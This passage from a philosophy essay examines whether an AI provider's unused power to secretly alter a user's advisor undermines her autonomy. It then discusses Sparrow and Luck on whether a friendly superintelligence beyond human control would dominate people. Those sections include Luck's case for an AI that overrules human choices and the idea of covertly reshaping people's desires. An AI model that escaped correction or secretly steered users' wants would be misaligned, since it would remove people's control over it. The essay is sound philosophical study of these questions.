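Humphries' reply works less well against paternalistic laws. Suppose a parliament, after proper debate, banned advisors like Ana's to protect their users. If citizens had enough control over the parliament, Pettit would not call the ban domination. Even an intervention that did involve domination might be brief and end a much longer period of domination. Someone who only wanted to maximize people's autonomy might accept that exchange.

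Christman distinguishes *valuing* autonomy from *respecting* it. Someone who values autonomy wants to protect it and perhaps bring about more of it, while someone who respects it accepts limits on what she may do to a person. A defender of Oshana could use this distinction to argue that people's minds entitle them to respect, while their social position shows what we should try to improve.

On this view, when someone's circumstances deprive her of autonomy, others should change the circumstances rather than override her decisions. Joseph Raz's example of the Hounded Woman makes this plausible. She is on a desert island with a wild animal that hunts her, and she can think only of survival. Raz says she does not lead an autonomous life, because her options are inadequate. If a sailor landed there, he should deal with the animal. Her lack of autonomy would not entitle him to decide where she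 should live afterwards.

This answer suits Ana well, because Bea's position shows what needs to change. Ana could keep her advisor and also get notice of changes, a chance to object and an easy way to leave. She would lose nothing she values. A government might have to force these protections on her provider, but that would not override any of Ana's choices.

Other changes to people's circumstances, such as closing the Pirzadi shrine, are not so harmless. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer might use a free AI advisor to understand her landlord's letters. A rule that drove the advisor off the market would end the provider's power over her but leave her to interpret the letters without help. Some changes even override people's choices. Khader mentions Clare Chambers, who defends a ban on breast implants as possibly the best way to free women from the expectation of having large breasts. So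 the reply meets Khader's objection only if reformers ask the people affected what they would lose, and give their answers real weight.

Ana's sister can act without deleting the account. Christman argues that leaving Irina alone would also fail her, and that the aid worker should discuss Irina's values and options with her as someone capable of deciding. Ana's sister could likewise tell Ana what the provider can do and help her think about it. If Ana then starts keeping copies of her notes elsewhere, she will have gained some control. If she prefers to carry on as before, her sister can continue to disagree but should not interfere with the account.

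These replies make another of Khader's objections harder to answer. If people's minds protect them from paternalism, and we can already describe bad social conditions as a lack of opportunity, it is unclear what we gain by calling good conditions part of autonomy. We can say that Lydia's opportunities are unjustly worse than those of her white male colleagues without mentioning her autonomy.

In an abstract for an earlier conference version of his paper, Humphries insists that no theory about satisfying authentic desires could replace the relational one. He is right, because Ana's and Bea's desires could be equally authentic and equally well satisfied even if only Ana were dominated. But he also says the relational theory draws on republican ideas of non-domination, and republicans can already describe Ana's complaint as a loss of freedom.

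Oshana could answer that being unfree in one choice differs from lacking authority over one's life. This is a good answer if Ana relies on her advisor for nearly every important decision. But if she consults it only about her career, "domination" already describes what is wrong, and calling her non-autonomous as well mainly adds the risk that someone will take the label as permission to decide for her.

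## Whether unused influence can make a preference inauthentic

Suppose that Ana's provider does dominate her, or that its power leaves her with less authority over her own life. Someone who also thinks that her wish to teach is less her own might argue as follows:

1. Ana's provider has uncontrolled power over the advisor that helped her form the wish.
2. So the provider dominates her, or reduces her global autonomy.
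3. So her wish to teach is less her own than Bea's.

Pettit and Oshana give reasons for the step from 1 to 2. But 3 does not follow from 2, since a slave's love of music can be his own even though his master could forbid him to sing.

The argument therefore needs another premise. Neither Pettit nor Oshana takes this step, so the four candidates below are reconstructions, though each has some basis in what philosophers have written:

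- A preference is a person's own only if she has a certain standing towards others.
- A preference that a person has only by someone else's leave is not her own.
- Awareness of someone's power over her changes what a person lets herself want.
- If a person could not detect steering, she cannot know that her preference is unsteered.

### Does authenticity require a certain standing?

A theory that gives great weight to unused power is the most likely to support the idea that authenticity requires a certain standing. Garnett offers such a theory in *The Autonomous Life*. He holds that a person is autonomous to the extent that others would find it difficult to subject her to their wills. In his view, critical reflection and a sense of one's own worth matter because they make people harder to push around.

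Someone can get a person to do something by changing her options or her preferences. According to Garnett, changing her options subjects her to the other's will only if it leaves her no reasonable alternative, so a trivial threat does not count. Changing her preferences does so only if she would not endorse the other's intention if she knew of it. If a smoker hires a hypnotist to weaken his craving, she does not subject him to her will by weakening it, but she does if she also secretly gives him a desire to buy her book.

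For Garnett, autonomy depends on how well a person could resist such treatment, whether or not anyone tries it. He says that someone who is easy to manipulate is not autonomous, even if nobody happens to manipulate them. His theory therefore implies that Ana is less autonomous than Bea, because Ana has less protection against her provider. She may still be autonomous overall, since Garnett requires only enough resistance, and Ana has legal rights, self-respect and a critical mind.

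But Garnett says that his theory is about agents, not their choices or attitudes. Garnett (2014), in *Autonomy as Social Independence*, adds that we use the idea of autonomy for several purposes. One is to identify actions that "speak for" a person, which matters when we ask whether she really consented or deserves blame. Another is to identify something good in a life, that the person runs it herself, and Garnett's theory is only about this good. He also does without any idea of a true self, and counts whatever occurs in a person's conscious life as hers. In that thin sense, Ana's wish is hers simply because she has it.

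A preference can be hard for other people to change without being authentic. This is a problem for anyone who extends Garnett's idea to say that a preference is authentic to the extent that others would find it hard to change. In his example, a school drills its pupils so thoroughly that they never question what they learned. A former pupil might hold a belief that nobody alive could change, but it is hardly his own, because his teachers put it there and he has never examined it, and his resistance to influence now does not undo what they did.

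Timing raises another difficulty. Suppose a law comes into force at midnight and gives Ana all the protections Bea has. If authenticity depends on a person's present standing, Ana's wish becomes more her own while she is asleep. A slave can become free overnight in this way because freedom, in the republican sense, is a standing, but it is much stranger to say that a wish can become more authentic overnight. If authenticity depends instead on Ana's standing when she formed the wish, the wish will remain less her own for life, even if she teaches happily for thirty years and never consults an advisor again.

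A determined relational theorist could accept either result. Some facts about a person can change before anything changes in the person. For example, a woman becomes a widow the moment her husband dies abroad. But we would need a reason to think that authenticity is one of these facts. Saying that Ana's wish seems less her own doesn't provide one, because the premise was supposed to establish that it is.

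Oshana's substantive independence, at least as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is the requirement in the literature closest to this premise. It requires a person to be free of external constraint, especially from other people, when she forms her desires and plans. Ana seems to meet this requirement, since nobody constrained the conversations in which she came to want to teach. One could reply that the provider's power was itself a constraint, because Ana formed her wish only with the provider's permission.

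### A preference held by someone's leave

Pettit says that people under someone's standby control choose as they wish "only because the standby controller allows them to do so". He is writing about freedom of choice, but one could say something similar about Ana's preference. If the company had wanted her to stay in law, it could have altered her advisor, and she might never have thought of teaching. So she wants to teach only because the company let her come to want it.

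"Only because" is ambiguous here. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch (2023) discusses nudges, small changes to how options are presented, such as putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria. He compares explaining a choice by a nudge to explaining a fire. A fire needs both oxygen and a match, but we normally explain it by mentioning the match.

Like the oxygen, the provider's restraint may be necessary for Ana to want to teach. But if a friend asked why she wanted to, "my provider didn't change my advisor" would be a baffling answer. She would more sensibly say that she likes explaining things to people who are nervous.

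Enoch adds that good explanations depend on context. In a laboratory that is supposed to be free of oxygen, an oxygen leak may explain a fire. If most providers steered lawyers away from teaching, the restraint of Ana's provider might likewise help explain why she, unlike most lawyers, wants to teach. Even then, it would explain only why nothing interfered with her wish, and her reasons for wanting to teach would be the same.

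The word "own" is also ambiguous. Someone who lives in a flat only with the owner's permission does not own it. But a preference is a person's own in roughly the sense that a poem is the work of the person who wrote it. Suppose a censor in a dictatorship could confiscate a poet's notebook at any time. She can write only because he allows it, and she has little freedom of speech, but she is still the author of her poems.

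A critic could object that Ana's provider is more involved than the censor because it runs the advisor she talked things through with, as if the censor also ran the poet's writing class. The advisor helped produce Ana's wish, but Bea's advisor gave the same help in the same words. If that help makes a wish less authentic, it does so equally for both women, regardless of how much control each has over her advisor.

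### Frankfurt's intervener

Since Frankfurt's paper *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), philosophers have argued about people who stand ready to intervene but never do. Frankfurt argued against the principle that a person is morally responsible for what he has done only if he could have done otherwise.

In Frankfurt's example, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his involvement. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones were going to decide against the action, Black would make him decide in favour of it, for instance by hypnotising him or tampering with his brain. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, even though he could not have done otherwise, because Black's readiness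 to intervene played no part in what Jones did.

We can adapt the example so that Black wants Jones to have a certain desire, such as the desire to become a teacher. Jones comes to have it by himself, just as he would have if Black had never existed, so it is hard to see how Black could make it any less his. Black is also more of a threat than Ana's provider, because he has a particular aim for Jones, watches him closely and would certainly step in, whereas the provider only could. If Jones's desire is his own, it seems that Ana's must be too.

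One objection is that Frankfurt's conclusion is about responsibility, and a person can be responsible without being autonomous. Enoch (2020) suggests in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* that someone could be fully responsible for choosing a much less autonomous life, such as that of a cult member who follows her leader's detailed rules without question. Kauppinen connects responsibility and autonomy more closely, because he thinks that autonomous actions reveal who a person is and that she can therefore be held answerable for them. But he infers responsibility from autonomy, and Frankfurt's example would need an inference from responsibility to autonomy.

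A theorist who thinks that autonomy requires the freedom to do otherwise could also accept that Jones is responsible but deny that he acts autonomously. She might add that debates about free will have little to do with relational autonomy, as Mackenzie and Stoljar suggested in 2000. Holroyd disagrees in *The metaphysics of relational autonomy* (2011). She argues, for example, that Stoljar's conditions for autonomous choice are in tension with incompatibilism, the view that nobody could be free in a world where earlier events determined everything. If she is right, relational theorists may not be able to set aside examples like Frankfurt's.

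Frankfurt's conclusion about responsibility therefore doesn't settle whether Ana's wish is authentic, but his reason for it is more helpful. He disregards Black because Black contributed nothing to what Jones did. On Frankfurt's and Christman's later accounts, authenticity depends on how a person's attitudes fit together or how she came to have them, and Black affected neither in Jones's case.

The same reasoning does not show that Jones runs his own life. If Black is ready to overrule any of Jones's decisions for thirty years, Oshana and Garnett can reasonably say that Jones lacks global autonomy, even if every decision he makes is his own.

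Black would deserve some credit for Jones's desires if he had ever removed one. In thirty years he never did, so he deserves none, even though, as a critic might point out, Jones could not have kept a desire that Black disliked. A gardener who pulls up every flower that isn't white can take credit for a white garden, but not if only white flowers ever came up, even if he was ready to pull up any others. Similarly, a provider that steered some of its users away from teaching would be partly responsible for how many of them wanted to teach, but not for the wish of a user it left alone.

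### When a user knows about the power

Ana has never thought about her provider's power, but suppose she learns about it and about the fact that the company earns most of its money from law firms. She suspects that the company would like her to stay a lawyer. She stops mentioning teaching to her advisor, then gradually stops thinking about it, and a year later she no longer wants to teach. Like a slave who flatters her master, she has adapted to a power that nobody has used against her.

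In a more extreme example from Garnett, a husband flies into a violent rage whenever he doesn't get what he wants, so his wife's only reasonable choice is to make sure that he does. Garnett says that she is subject to his will even though he isn't trying to control her and hardly thinks about her.

Enoch's theory explains why preferences formed in this way may not be fully a person's own. He argues that a preference is less than fully autonomous if conditions that violate the person's rights shaped it in the appropriate way. His main example is a woman in a patriarchal society who starves herself so that her husband can eat more than he needs. She identifies with this preference completely, so she passes Frankfurt's test, but Enoch thinks her endorsement may only show how deeply the oppression has affected her.

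He makes the same point with Elster's fox. If the grapes are just out of reach, nobody has wronged the fox, and his loss of interest in them is not this kind of failure of autonomy. But if the fox had a right to the grapes and Aesop took them away for the sake of his story, the fox's new preference is not autonomous.

So if the provider's power violates Ana's rights, and she gives up teaching because of that power, there are good grounds for saying that her new preference is less her own. But the power would then have *caused* her preference through her beliefs, even if the company did nothing. The original question was about a power that has had no influence.

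Enoch's theory does not support the same conclusion about the original Ana. Her provider's power may be just as unjust, but it did not shape her wish. His theory is also evidence against the idea that authenticity depends only on a person's standing. Enoch gives injustice a central place and makes moral judgements about how people come to have their preferences, yet he counts an injustice against a preference only if the injustice helped to shape that preference.

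We can separate the power from the belief by supposing that Bea hears a false rumour that *her* provider can secretly change her advisor. She too stops mentioning teaching and eventually loses interest in it. Her provider has no such power, so the power cannot have shaped her new preference. Enoch allows that resting on a false belief may also make a preference less than fully autonomous, so Bea's may be defective for that reason. Either way, the women have changed because of what they believe about their providers. An unused power that someone has never heard of cannot affect her in this way.

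### Not being able to tell

If Ana's provider had steered her without leaving any trace, she would remember everything just as she does now. It seems to follow that she cannot know it didn't steer her.

We might question even this, since people know many things without being able to rule out every possible deception, and Ana could have good reason to think that the company has no interest in how many of its users become teachers. But even if she doesn't know, her wish could still be authentic, just as a drawing could be by Rembrandt even if the only papers that could prove it were destroyed.

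Enoch notices a similar problem with nudges. Research may show that more people choose the salad when it is at eye level, but not whether a particular diner would have chosen it anyway. Enoch suggests that such a diner may lose the "knowable achievement" of resisting the fries without help. Unlike the diner, Ana has not had anything rearranged for her, so she may well have formed her wish without being steered and lack only the knowledge that she did.

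Buijsman and colleagues come close to making knowledge part of authenticity when they propose that a change in someone's values is authentic only if she could in principle become aware of it. But Ana is aware of how her values changed, and the change she could not have detected never happened. If authenticity required people to rule out every hidden influence, hardly anyone would have an authentic preference, because nobody can trace all the remarks, advertisements and childhood experiences behind their tastes.

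Ana still lacks a valuable kind of reassurance. If Bea wonders whether her provider has steered her, she can remind herself that it would have had to tell her about any change. Ana can't, and she is about to give up a lawyer's salary. She could get some reassurance another way, such as by spending a week in a primary school. If she still wants to teach afterwards, she will have better evidence that the work suits her, wherever the idea came from.

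This may also explain why people are inclined to call Ana's wish inauthentic. In real life we cannot stipulate that a company has never steered someone. Suppose that companies with this kind of power steer one user in five. An outsider who knows only about Ana's position should then think there is a 20 per cent chance that her provider steered her, and could reasonably treat her wish with some caution. But this doesn't make the wish 20 per cent inauthentic. The wish may be much less her own if the company did steer her, but if it didn't, the risk of steering doesn't make the wish any less hers.

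### Parents, spouses and friends

The argument may also count too many preferences as inauthentic. Enoch describes someone who raises holidays only after a good dinner, because he knows that his partner gives way more easily then. Someone who knew this trick but never used it would have unused influence, as would a friend who could make any plan sound exciting but didn't. If unused influence made preferences inauthentic, we would have few authentic preferences about anything we discuss with the people closest to us.

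Garnett accepts a similar conclusion about global autonomy. He says that we are all to some degree subject to the wills of our parents and teachers, and that a person who could create himself from nothing would be more autonomous than we are. This does not worry him, because he thinks autonomy requires only enough independence and is only one good among others. Someone who turns his back on society may gain some autonomy, but he gives up love and friendship. This view is sensible when applied to how independent a life is. It is far less plausible that a man's wish to retire becomes less his own because he talked it over with a persuasive wife who did not try to persuade him.

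Perhaps unused influence matters only under further conditions. The table sets out four that hold for Ana and compares her position with some others.

| Who could influence whom | No control over the power | Dependence | Would not notice its use | High cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's provider and Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bea's provider and Bea | No | Yes | No, if it gives notice | No |
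| A wife and her husband | Partly | Yes | Sometimes | Usually |
| A gifted friend and a woman she advises | Partly | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Parents and their small child | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No single condition is unique to Ana. Many husbands depend on their wives and would find it very hard to leave. A friend's influence may be invisible, because charm often works best when nobody notices it. Lack of control distinguishes Ana more clearly from the husband, who can argue, refuse and usually influence his wife in return. But even the combination of all four conditions isn't unique to her, because it also applies to a small child, who can't leave her parents at all.

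Suppose the child comes to love the piano. Her parents could have turned her against it without her ever knowing, but they did not try to influence her. If she still plays every evening at forty, nobody would say that her love of the piano is less her own because of what her parents could have done. A child's preferences may be less autonomous than an adult's for other reasons, such as her limited ability to reflect, but Ana does not have that limitation.

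We could add more conditions. Parents usually love their children, while a company may have shareholders to satisfy. A company may also hold the same power over millions of people, none of whom has comparable power over it. These are good reasons to worry more about providers than about parents, and to want laws that restrain providers. But they concern how dangerous or objectionable the power is. Like the first four conditions, they don't change how Ana came to want to teach.

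### Non-alienation and sovereignty

Enoch distinguishes two values that people call autonomy, and the distinction helps explain why both sides of this dispute seem to have a point. A person has autonomy as *non-alienation* in some matter to the extent that her own values or deep commitments determine how it goes. She has autonomy as *sovereignty* if she has the last word on it.

Sovereignty, or having the last word, can conflict with living by one's deepest commitments. Enoch imagines being deeply committed to a diet but giving in to a fancy dessert. The decision is his, so he is sovereign, but it goes against what he cares about most. If his son takes the dessert away, the evening fits Enoch's commitments better, but he no longer has the last word.

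Ana's wish to teach does well on non-alienation because it fits her values, she has reasons for it, and no injustice helped shape it. She is also sovereign over whether to become a teacher, because she can apply or stay in law. People who say her wish is her own are right about both non-alienation and sovereignty.

Ana is not sovereign over her advisor. Enoch says that a person can have or lack sovereignty over what others do to her and which options she has. He does not discuss unused powers in these examples, but it is natural to say that someone who can overrule a person without appeal has the last word even when he doesn't use that power. On this reading, the company has the last word about how Ana's advisor will behave, while Bea has at least some say about hers. So people who feel that Ana is missing something are also right. She lacks control over one of the main things that may shape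 her future wishes, though these people mistakenly look for the loss in her wish to teach.

Mackenzie's dimensions led to a similar split verdict, but Enoch adds a third element that shows what the provider's power threatens. He argues that full autonomy requires non-alienation *because of* sovereignty. If a skilful archer hits the target because a lucky gust carried the arrow there, her shot falls short of the full achievement. Similarly, suppose that Enoch keeps kosher but is easily tempted by bacon, and the owner of his cafeteria places it away from eye level to help him. He can still take the bacon, so he is sovereign, and leaving it alone is true to his commitments, so he is not alienated. But what the owner did now partly explains his success, and to that extent his choice is less autonomous.

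Ana's wish currently has all three elements. She decides what work to do, the decision fits her values, and it fits them because she did the thinking herself, with some help. The provider could weaken this last connection even with good intentions. If it noticed that she would be happier as a teacher and adjusted the advisor to mention schools more often, she might end up with the same wish and just as much reason for it. But the provider's adjustment would then be part of the explanation for why she became a teacher.

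## Sparrow and Luck on a friendly superintelligence

A provider that adjusted Ana's advisor for her own good would still be a company facing courts, regulators and rivals. Philosophers have also discussed a benevolent power that faces no such checks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. Suppose someone built one that cared about human welfare, and nobody could stop it from doing whatever it chose. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people would then be unfree. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) agrees but thinks this might not be so bad.

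### The pets of a kind owner

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that once computers had control, people would survive at their sufferance, and "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who worry about superintelligence hope to avoid relying on luck by solving the "Friendly AI problem", which is how to ensure that such a machine continues to care about human interests.

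Sparrow thinks that solving this problem would still leave people as pets. A kind owner may give a dog the run of the house, but the dog runs about only as long as the owner lets it. His argument applies Pettit's 1997 definition of domination:

1. A superintelligence would be able to interfere in people's choices.
2. Nothing people did could stop it.
3. A power to interfere is arbitrary if the people under it cannot check it, however kind its holder is.
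4. Whoever has arbitrary power to interfere in people's choices dominates them, even without using it.
5. People are unfree if someone or something dominates them.
6. So even a friendly superintelligence would make people unfree.

Steps 3 to 5 are ordinary republicanism. Sparrow takes step 2 from the writers he criticises. He calls it an article of faith among them that a superintelligence could outwit any attempt to limit its power, which is why they care so much about its motives. Someone who believes people could always switch the machine off can reject step 2, but then has less reason to worry about whether the machine is friendly.

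Sparrow takes no view on whether anyone will ever build a superintelligence, but he concludes that people who see a real risk of it should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

### Hostage to reason

A friendly superintelligence could ask people what they want before it acted. Suppose a dry region needs water. The machine explains the options, the residents vote for a pipeline rather than a dam, and the machine builds the pipeline. In Sparrow's terms, the machine would be the executive and the people would be the legislature.

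Sparrow thinks this suggestion has some merit but fails. He holds that power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason". This means that those who hold power must listen to reasons and justify what they do in terms that people accept, and that people who remain unconvinced must be able to stop them. For a government, the ultimate check is that its citizens can overthrow it.

The machine that holds a vote meets the requirement to listen. But if it decided after the vote that a dam would be better, the residents could not stop it. They are like the subjects of a king who consults them every week and has never yet ignored them. Even all of humanity acting together could not overthrow the machine.

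### Would never, could never want to, could not

Some accounts of Friendly AI ask for a guarantee that the machine will never turn on people. Such a guarantee could take three forms, which a locksmith and her neighbour can illustrate:

- *It would never harm people.* It has the means, but its motives will never lead it to use them. An honest locksmith would never break into her neighbour's house.
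- *It could never want to harm people.* It has the means, but its design rules out the motive. Imagine a locksmith whose nature makes it impossible for burglary to tempt her.
- *It could not harm people.* It lacks the means, or something else would stop it. The neighbour has a lock that the locksmith cannot open.

Sparrow admits that a supremely powerful machine that will never want to harm anyone pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He still thinks it would dominate people, because it could harm them if it wanted to. He says human freedom requires that the machine *could not* act against human interests, presumably because its design makes it impossible for it ever to want to.

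So Sparrow treats making a machine unable to want to harm people as a way of making it unable to harm them. But his own test, "If it wanted to, it could", applies equally to such a machine, because it has the same means of harming people. If the test shows domination when a machine merely never wants to harm people, it should also show domination when the machine could never want to.

He could instead drop the test and use Pettit's exception for inner obstacles, such as phobias. A design that made harmful wishes impossible might count as an inner obstacle. But then a good enough solution to the Friendly AI problem would leave people free after all.

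Sparrow suspects that nobody could impose such a design on a superintelligence. He is also unsure whether a system with built-in limits on what it can desire would be an agent, and so whether it would be genuinely intelligent. Luck answers that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. He allows that ruling out a much larger set of desires might make a difference.

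The third and more serious doubt is that a machine with fixed motives would have a fixed view of what is good for people, while people's own view might change. Suppose that engineers in the 1870s had built a machine whose motives would never lead it to act against human interests as the engineers understood them. Some doctors then believed that university study damaged women's health. If the engineers had agreed, the machine might still be keeping women out of universities, and no argument would change its view.

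The engineers could instead have built the machine to serve whatever people at any given time judge to be in their interests. It would then keep up with changes of opinion, but it could also influence those opinions.

### A parallel with God

Luck uses an analogy to explain why it matters whether Sparrow is right. People board planes although a few crash, because planes normally land safely. If the best they could hope for were a hijacking in which everyone was released after a few traumatic days, they wouldn't need to know the odds of a crash to decide to stay at home. Similarly, if the best possible outcome of building a superintelligence is bad, we don't need to calculate the chance of the worst to decide against building one.

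To test the argument, Luck puts God in the machine's place. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a being would know which action is best, and no irrational influence could keep it from acting accordingly, so it would also be perfectly good. The test requires only that this being could intervene in the world, even if it never does.

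Each step of Sparrow's argument seems to apply to God. God's goodness does not give people control, people could not overthrow God even if God consulted them, and they could not look God in the eye as equals. So someone who accepts the argument should want God not to exist. Luck expects this to trouble believers, and also atheists who would be glad to learn that God exists.

A consistent republican could accept the conclusion, or could dispute the parallel between God and the machine. God is good by definition in Luck's argument, but a machine would be friendly only if its designers had succeeded, and people would have to judge that from how it behaved. Luck can fairly reply that Sparrow also assumes the machine is friendly and still says it would dominate people.

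A better reply is that nobody decides whether God exists, while a few people would decide to build a superintelligence and put everyone else under its power, including those who objected. Someone can hope for a loving God and still deny that any company has the right to build one. People would therefore have a complaint against the superintelligence's makers that they could not have against anyone if God existed, though this does not show that life under the superintelligence would be bad.

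### Optimal freedom

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but he rejects the assumption that people should want to be as free as possible. He supports this with two imagined futures.

In both futures, a friendly superintelligence helps people develop technologies that transform them, and despite its efforts they become decadent. To protect their luxury, they decide to attack any alien civilisation that has, or nearly has, a superintelligence. In one future, the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, it can, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the machine prevents people from doing what they then want.

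Luck concludes that people should want *optimal* freedom, the most freedom they can have alongside a power that would interfere only when it was right to do so. Interference itself does some harm, so preventing a wrong does not always justify it. He thinks it would be wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop one from burning a child with a cigarette.

All these examples concern harm to someone else. Republicans already want laws that stop people from dominating others, so they too can want something to stop the attack on the aliens. It doesn't follow that a machine should have the power to overrule people's choices about their own lives, for example by keeping Ana in law because she would be happier there.

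Luck's two futures also leave out a third arrangement. While people were still sensible, they could have instructed the machine to block any unprovoked attack, and kept the power to change that instruction after a ten-year delay. The machine would then stop the attack on their terms, like the friend who keeps the key to the drinks cabinet. But a people determined to attack could wait ten years. So Luck can still say that sometimes only an uncontrolled power would prevent an atrocity, though in fewer cases than his two futures suggest.

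It is also unclear who would judge whether interference is right. Luck stipulates that the aliens have done nothing to deserve an attack, but suppose they were secretly preparing to invade, and the machine stopped humanity's defence because it mistook them for peaceful neighbours. The people living through this might be unable to tell it from the case in which the machine was right. Luck expects a superintelligence to understand borderline cases much better than we do. That is plausible for factual questions, such as what the aliens intend, but less plausible for how much freedom people should give up to prevent a given harm. Well-informed people disagree about the latter, and nobody could correct the machine if it got the answer wrong.

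Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate people. But he claims that if it were, and its existence were still bad, the reason would not be that people had less freedom. His examples don't support a claim this strong. A surgeon may be right to amputate a leg to save a patient's life, but the patient has still lost a leg. Someone who sees the lost freedom in the same way has a reason to keep looking for a way to prevent atrocities that takes away less of it, unlike someone who thinks that nothing bad has happened.

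Sparrow could accept much of this. He does not deny that people should agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, though he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular. He and Luck therefore disagree mainly about how much weight to give the loss of freedom.

### Parents and children

Luck also appeals to parenthood, citing Gheaus's *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* (2021). Gheaus argues that parents cannot raise children well without dominating them to some degree. Parents make countless quick decisions and cannot always put the child first. Sharing a life with a child also means sometimes choosing the outing the parent prefers. To prevent every misuse of this power, outsiders would have to watch families constantly, which would destroy the intimacy children need. Luck suggests that people might likewise be better off with a superintelligence that can overrule them.

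Gheaus's argument does not transfer easily to adults, partly because her idea of domination differs from Pettit's. Pettit now makes domination depend on whether people control the power they are subject to. Small children do not have the authority to control how adults treat them, so Gheaus asks instead whether the adults' power tracks the child's interests. Adults do have authority over their own lives, so a machine that served their interests perfectly would still need their permission.

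Luck concedes that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not. He notes that someone could argue that humans, like children, are too immature to govern themselves, but he does not argue this himself. The argument would be weak if it relied only on the machine's greater intelligence. Being much cleverer than her neighbours does not give a woman the right to run their lives. Parents may decide for a small child because she cannot yet manage her own life, not because they are more intelligent.

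Gheaus's reason for tolerating domination is also specific to families. She says children need affectionate human beings "rather than robots". A superintelligence might offer cures for diseases or protection from war, but these benefits do not obviously require it to be beyond control in the way that intimacy requires privacy.

She adds that children have an interest in being raised by people who hold some dominating power, but not in those people using it. Luck's second future is better than the first only because the machine uses its power.

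Gheaus also finds the remaining domination regrettable, although she thinks other goods outweigh it. She wants to reduce it by giving every child lasting relationships with several caring adults, none of whom could shut the others out except for the child's sake. If care at home failed, the child could turn to another of these adults, and she would have more freedom to choose as she got older. A superintelligence that nobody could leave or outgrow would be much closer to the parental monopoly that Gheaus opposes.

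### Does a dominator need a will?

Republicans usually hold that only agents can dominate. Bad weather and disease can ruin people's lives, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that they dominate people only metaphorically, because domination is a complaint against other people. A family living below a volcano may be in more danger than a slave, but they have no master. If a superintelligence had no will of its own, people might depend on it as the family depends on the volcano staying quiet.

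In his 2026 paper, Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. He does not mention consciousness or feelings, and he counts companies and states as agents. A superintelligence that made its own plans would easily qualify. It would also have to know that it had the power to interfere, but a machine clever enough to outwit humanity presumably would know this.

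Even a system that can only follow ready-made plans may count as dominating people. Pettit's example is a team of lifeguards with a set plan for each kind of emergency. He says they would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

Sparrow doubts that a machine with built-in limits on its desires would be an agent. But if it isn't one, it cannot dominate anybody, and his republican objection would not apply. People would rely on it as farmers rely on regular rain. They could still worry that it might go wrong, but that is a worry about risk, which the Friendly AI researchers already share.

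A system with no will may still have an agent behind it. If someone can open a dam above a village, the villagers depend on her as well as on the river. In some warehouses, algorithms set workloads and cut the hours of workers who fall short, or even dismiss them, and the workers typically have no way to challenge these decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions such warehouses as a possible example of mastery without a master. Republicans usually reply that agents dominate *through* such systems, so the dominator here would be the company that runs the warehouse. Maas's *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (2024) describes a power relation between citizens and AI systems in sectors such as healthcare and finance, and places the systems' developers and deployers on the side with power.

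That reply works for Ana's advisor, which her provider can change, but not for Sparrow's superintelligence, which nobody can control once it is running. The reply also implies that only the owner can dominate the warehouse workers. On that view, if he died without heirs and the algorithm went on assigning shifts and dismissing people, their domination would end with his death, although nothing would change on the warehouse floor. More plausibly, the algorithm itself dominates them, as an agent in Pettit's undemanding sense, or domination does not always require an agent.

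### Power over what people want

Sparrow and Luck both discuss a machine that could interfere with what people choose to do. But a superintelligence might also be able to change what people want, and Pettit's list of ways to interfere in a choice, such as removing or misrepresenting an option, does not obviously cover this. Suppose a machine tells people true and touching stories about gardening, year after year, until nobody is interested in exploring space. Space travel is still as open to them as it was before, and the machine has never said anything false about it.

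A republican could reply that the list should include changing people's desires. *Digital Domination* (2025) takes a step in this direction by arguing that the algorithms behind digital advertising and social media threaten republican liberty, partly because they can subconsciously influence how people think and act. With this addition, a machine that could reshape people's desires would dominate them even if it left all their options unchanged.

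Power over people's desires would also make the machine harder to hold accountable through reason. People can check a government because they can remain unconvinced by it. If a machine could convince them of anything, even a working off switch might not protect them, because they might never want to use it. Building a machine to serve whatever people judged to be in their interests would not be enough either, because it could meet that goal by changing their judgement.

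Luck's optimal freedom also becomes harder to apply. In his second future, people know that the machine has stopped their attack, so they can resent it and argue with it. If it had instead removed their wish to attack a century earlier, without anyone noticing, it would never have had to stop them from doing anything they wanted. If interference is bad only to the extent that it frustrates people's choices, this method looks less bad, but many people would find it more disturbing. Luck would need to say when it is right to change people's desires as well as when it is right to thwart them.

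Gheaus comes closer to this problem because parents shape what their children value. She says republicans must object to this power to the extent that parents could use it against the child's interests, even when they do not use it at all. An excerpt from Justice Everywhere's *A puzzle of liberal childrearing* makes the related point that children get most of their early influences from a very few adults, who are usually much alike. Still, a woman who grew up in a strict religious home can later meet people with other upbringings and come to object to her own. If one machine had shaped everyone's values, she would have nobody to compare herself with.

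All this assumes that the machine has used its power. If it has not changed people's desires, those desires are still their own, just as Ana's wish to teach is her own, even though the machine could change them at any time.

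## Who can change today's AI advisors, and how far people rely on them

Ana's case depends on four factual assumptions about AI advisors: her provider can alter her advisor, the advisor could influence what she wants, she relies on it, and leaving it would be hard. The case applies to real advisors only if these assumptions are true of them.

### How a provider can change an advisor

Most AI advisors use large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge numbers of examples. The model usually runs on the provider's computers rather than the user's, so the provider can change it without asking anyone.

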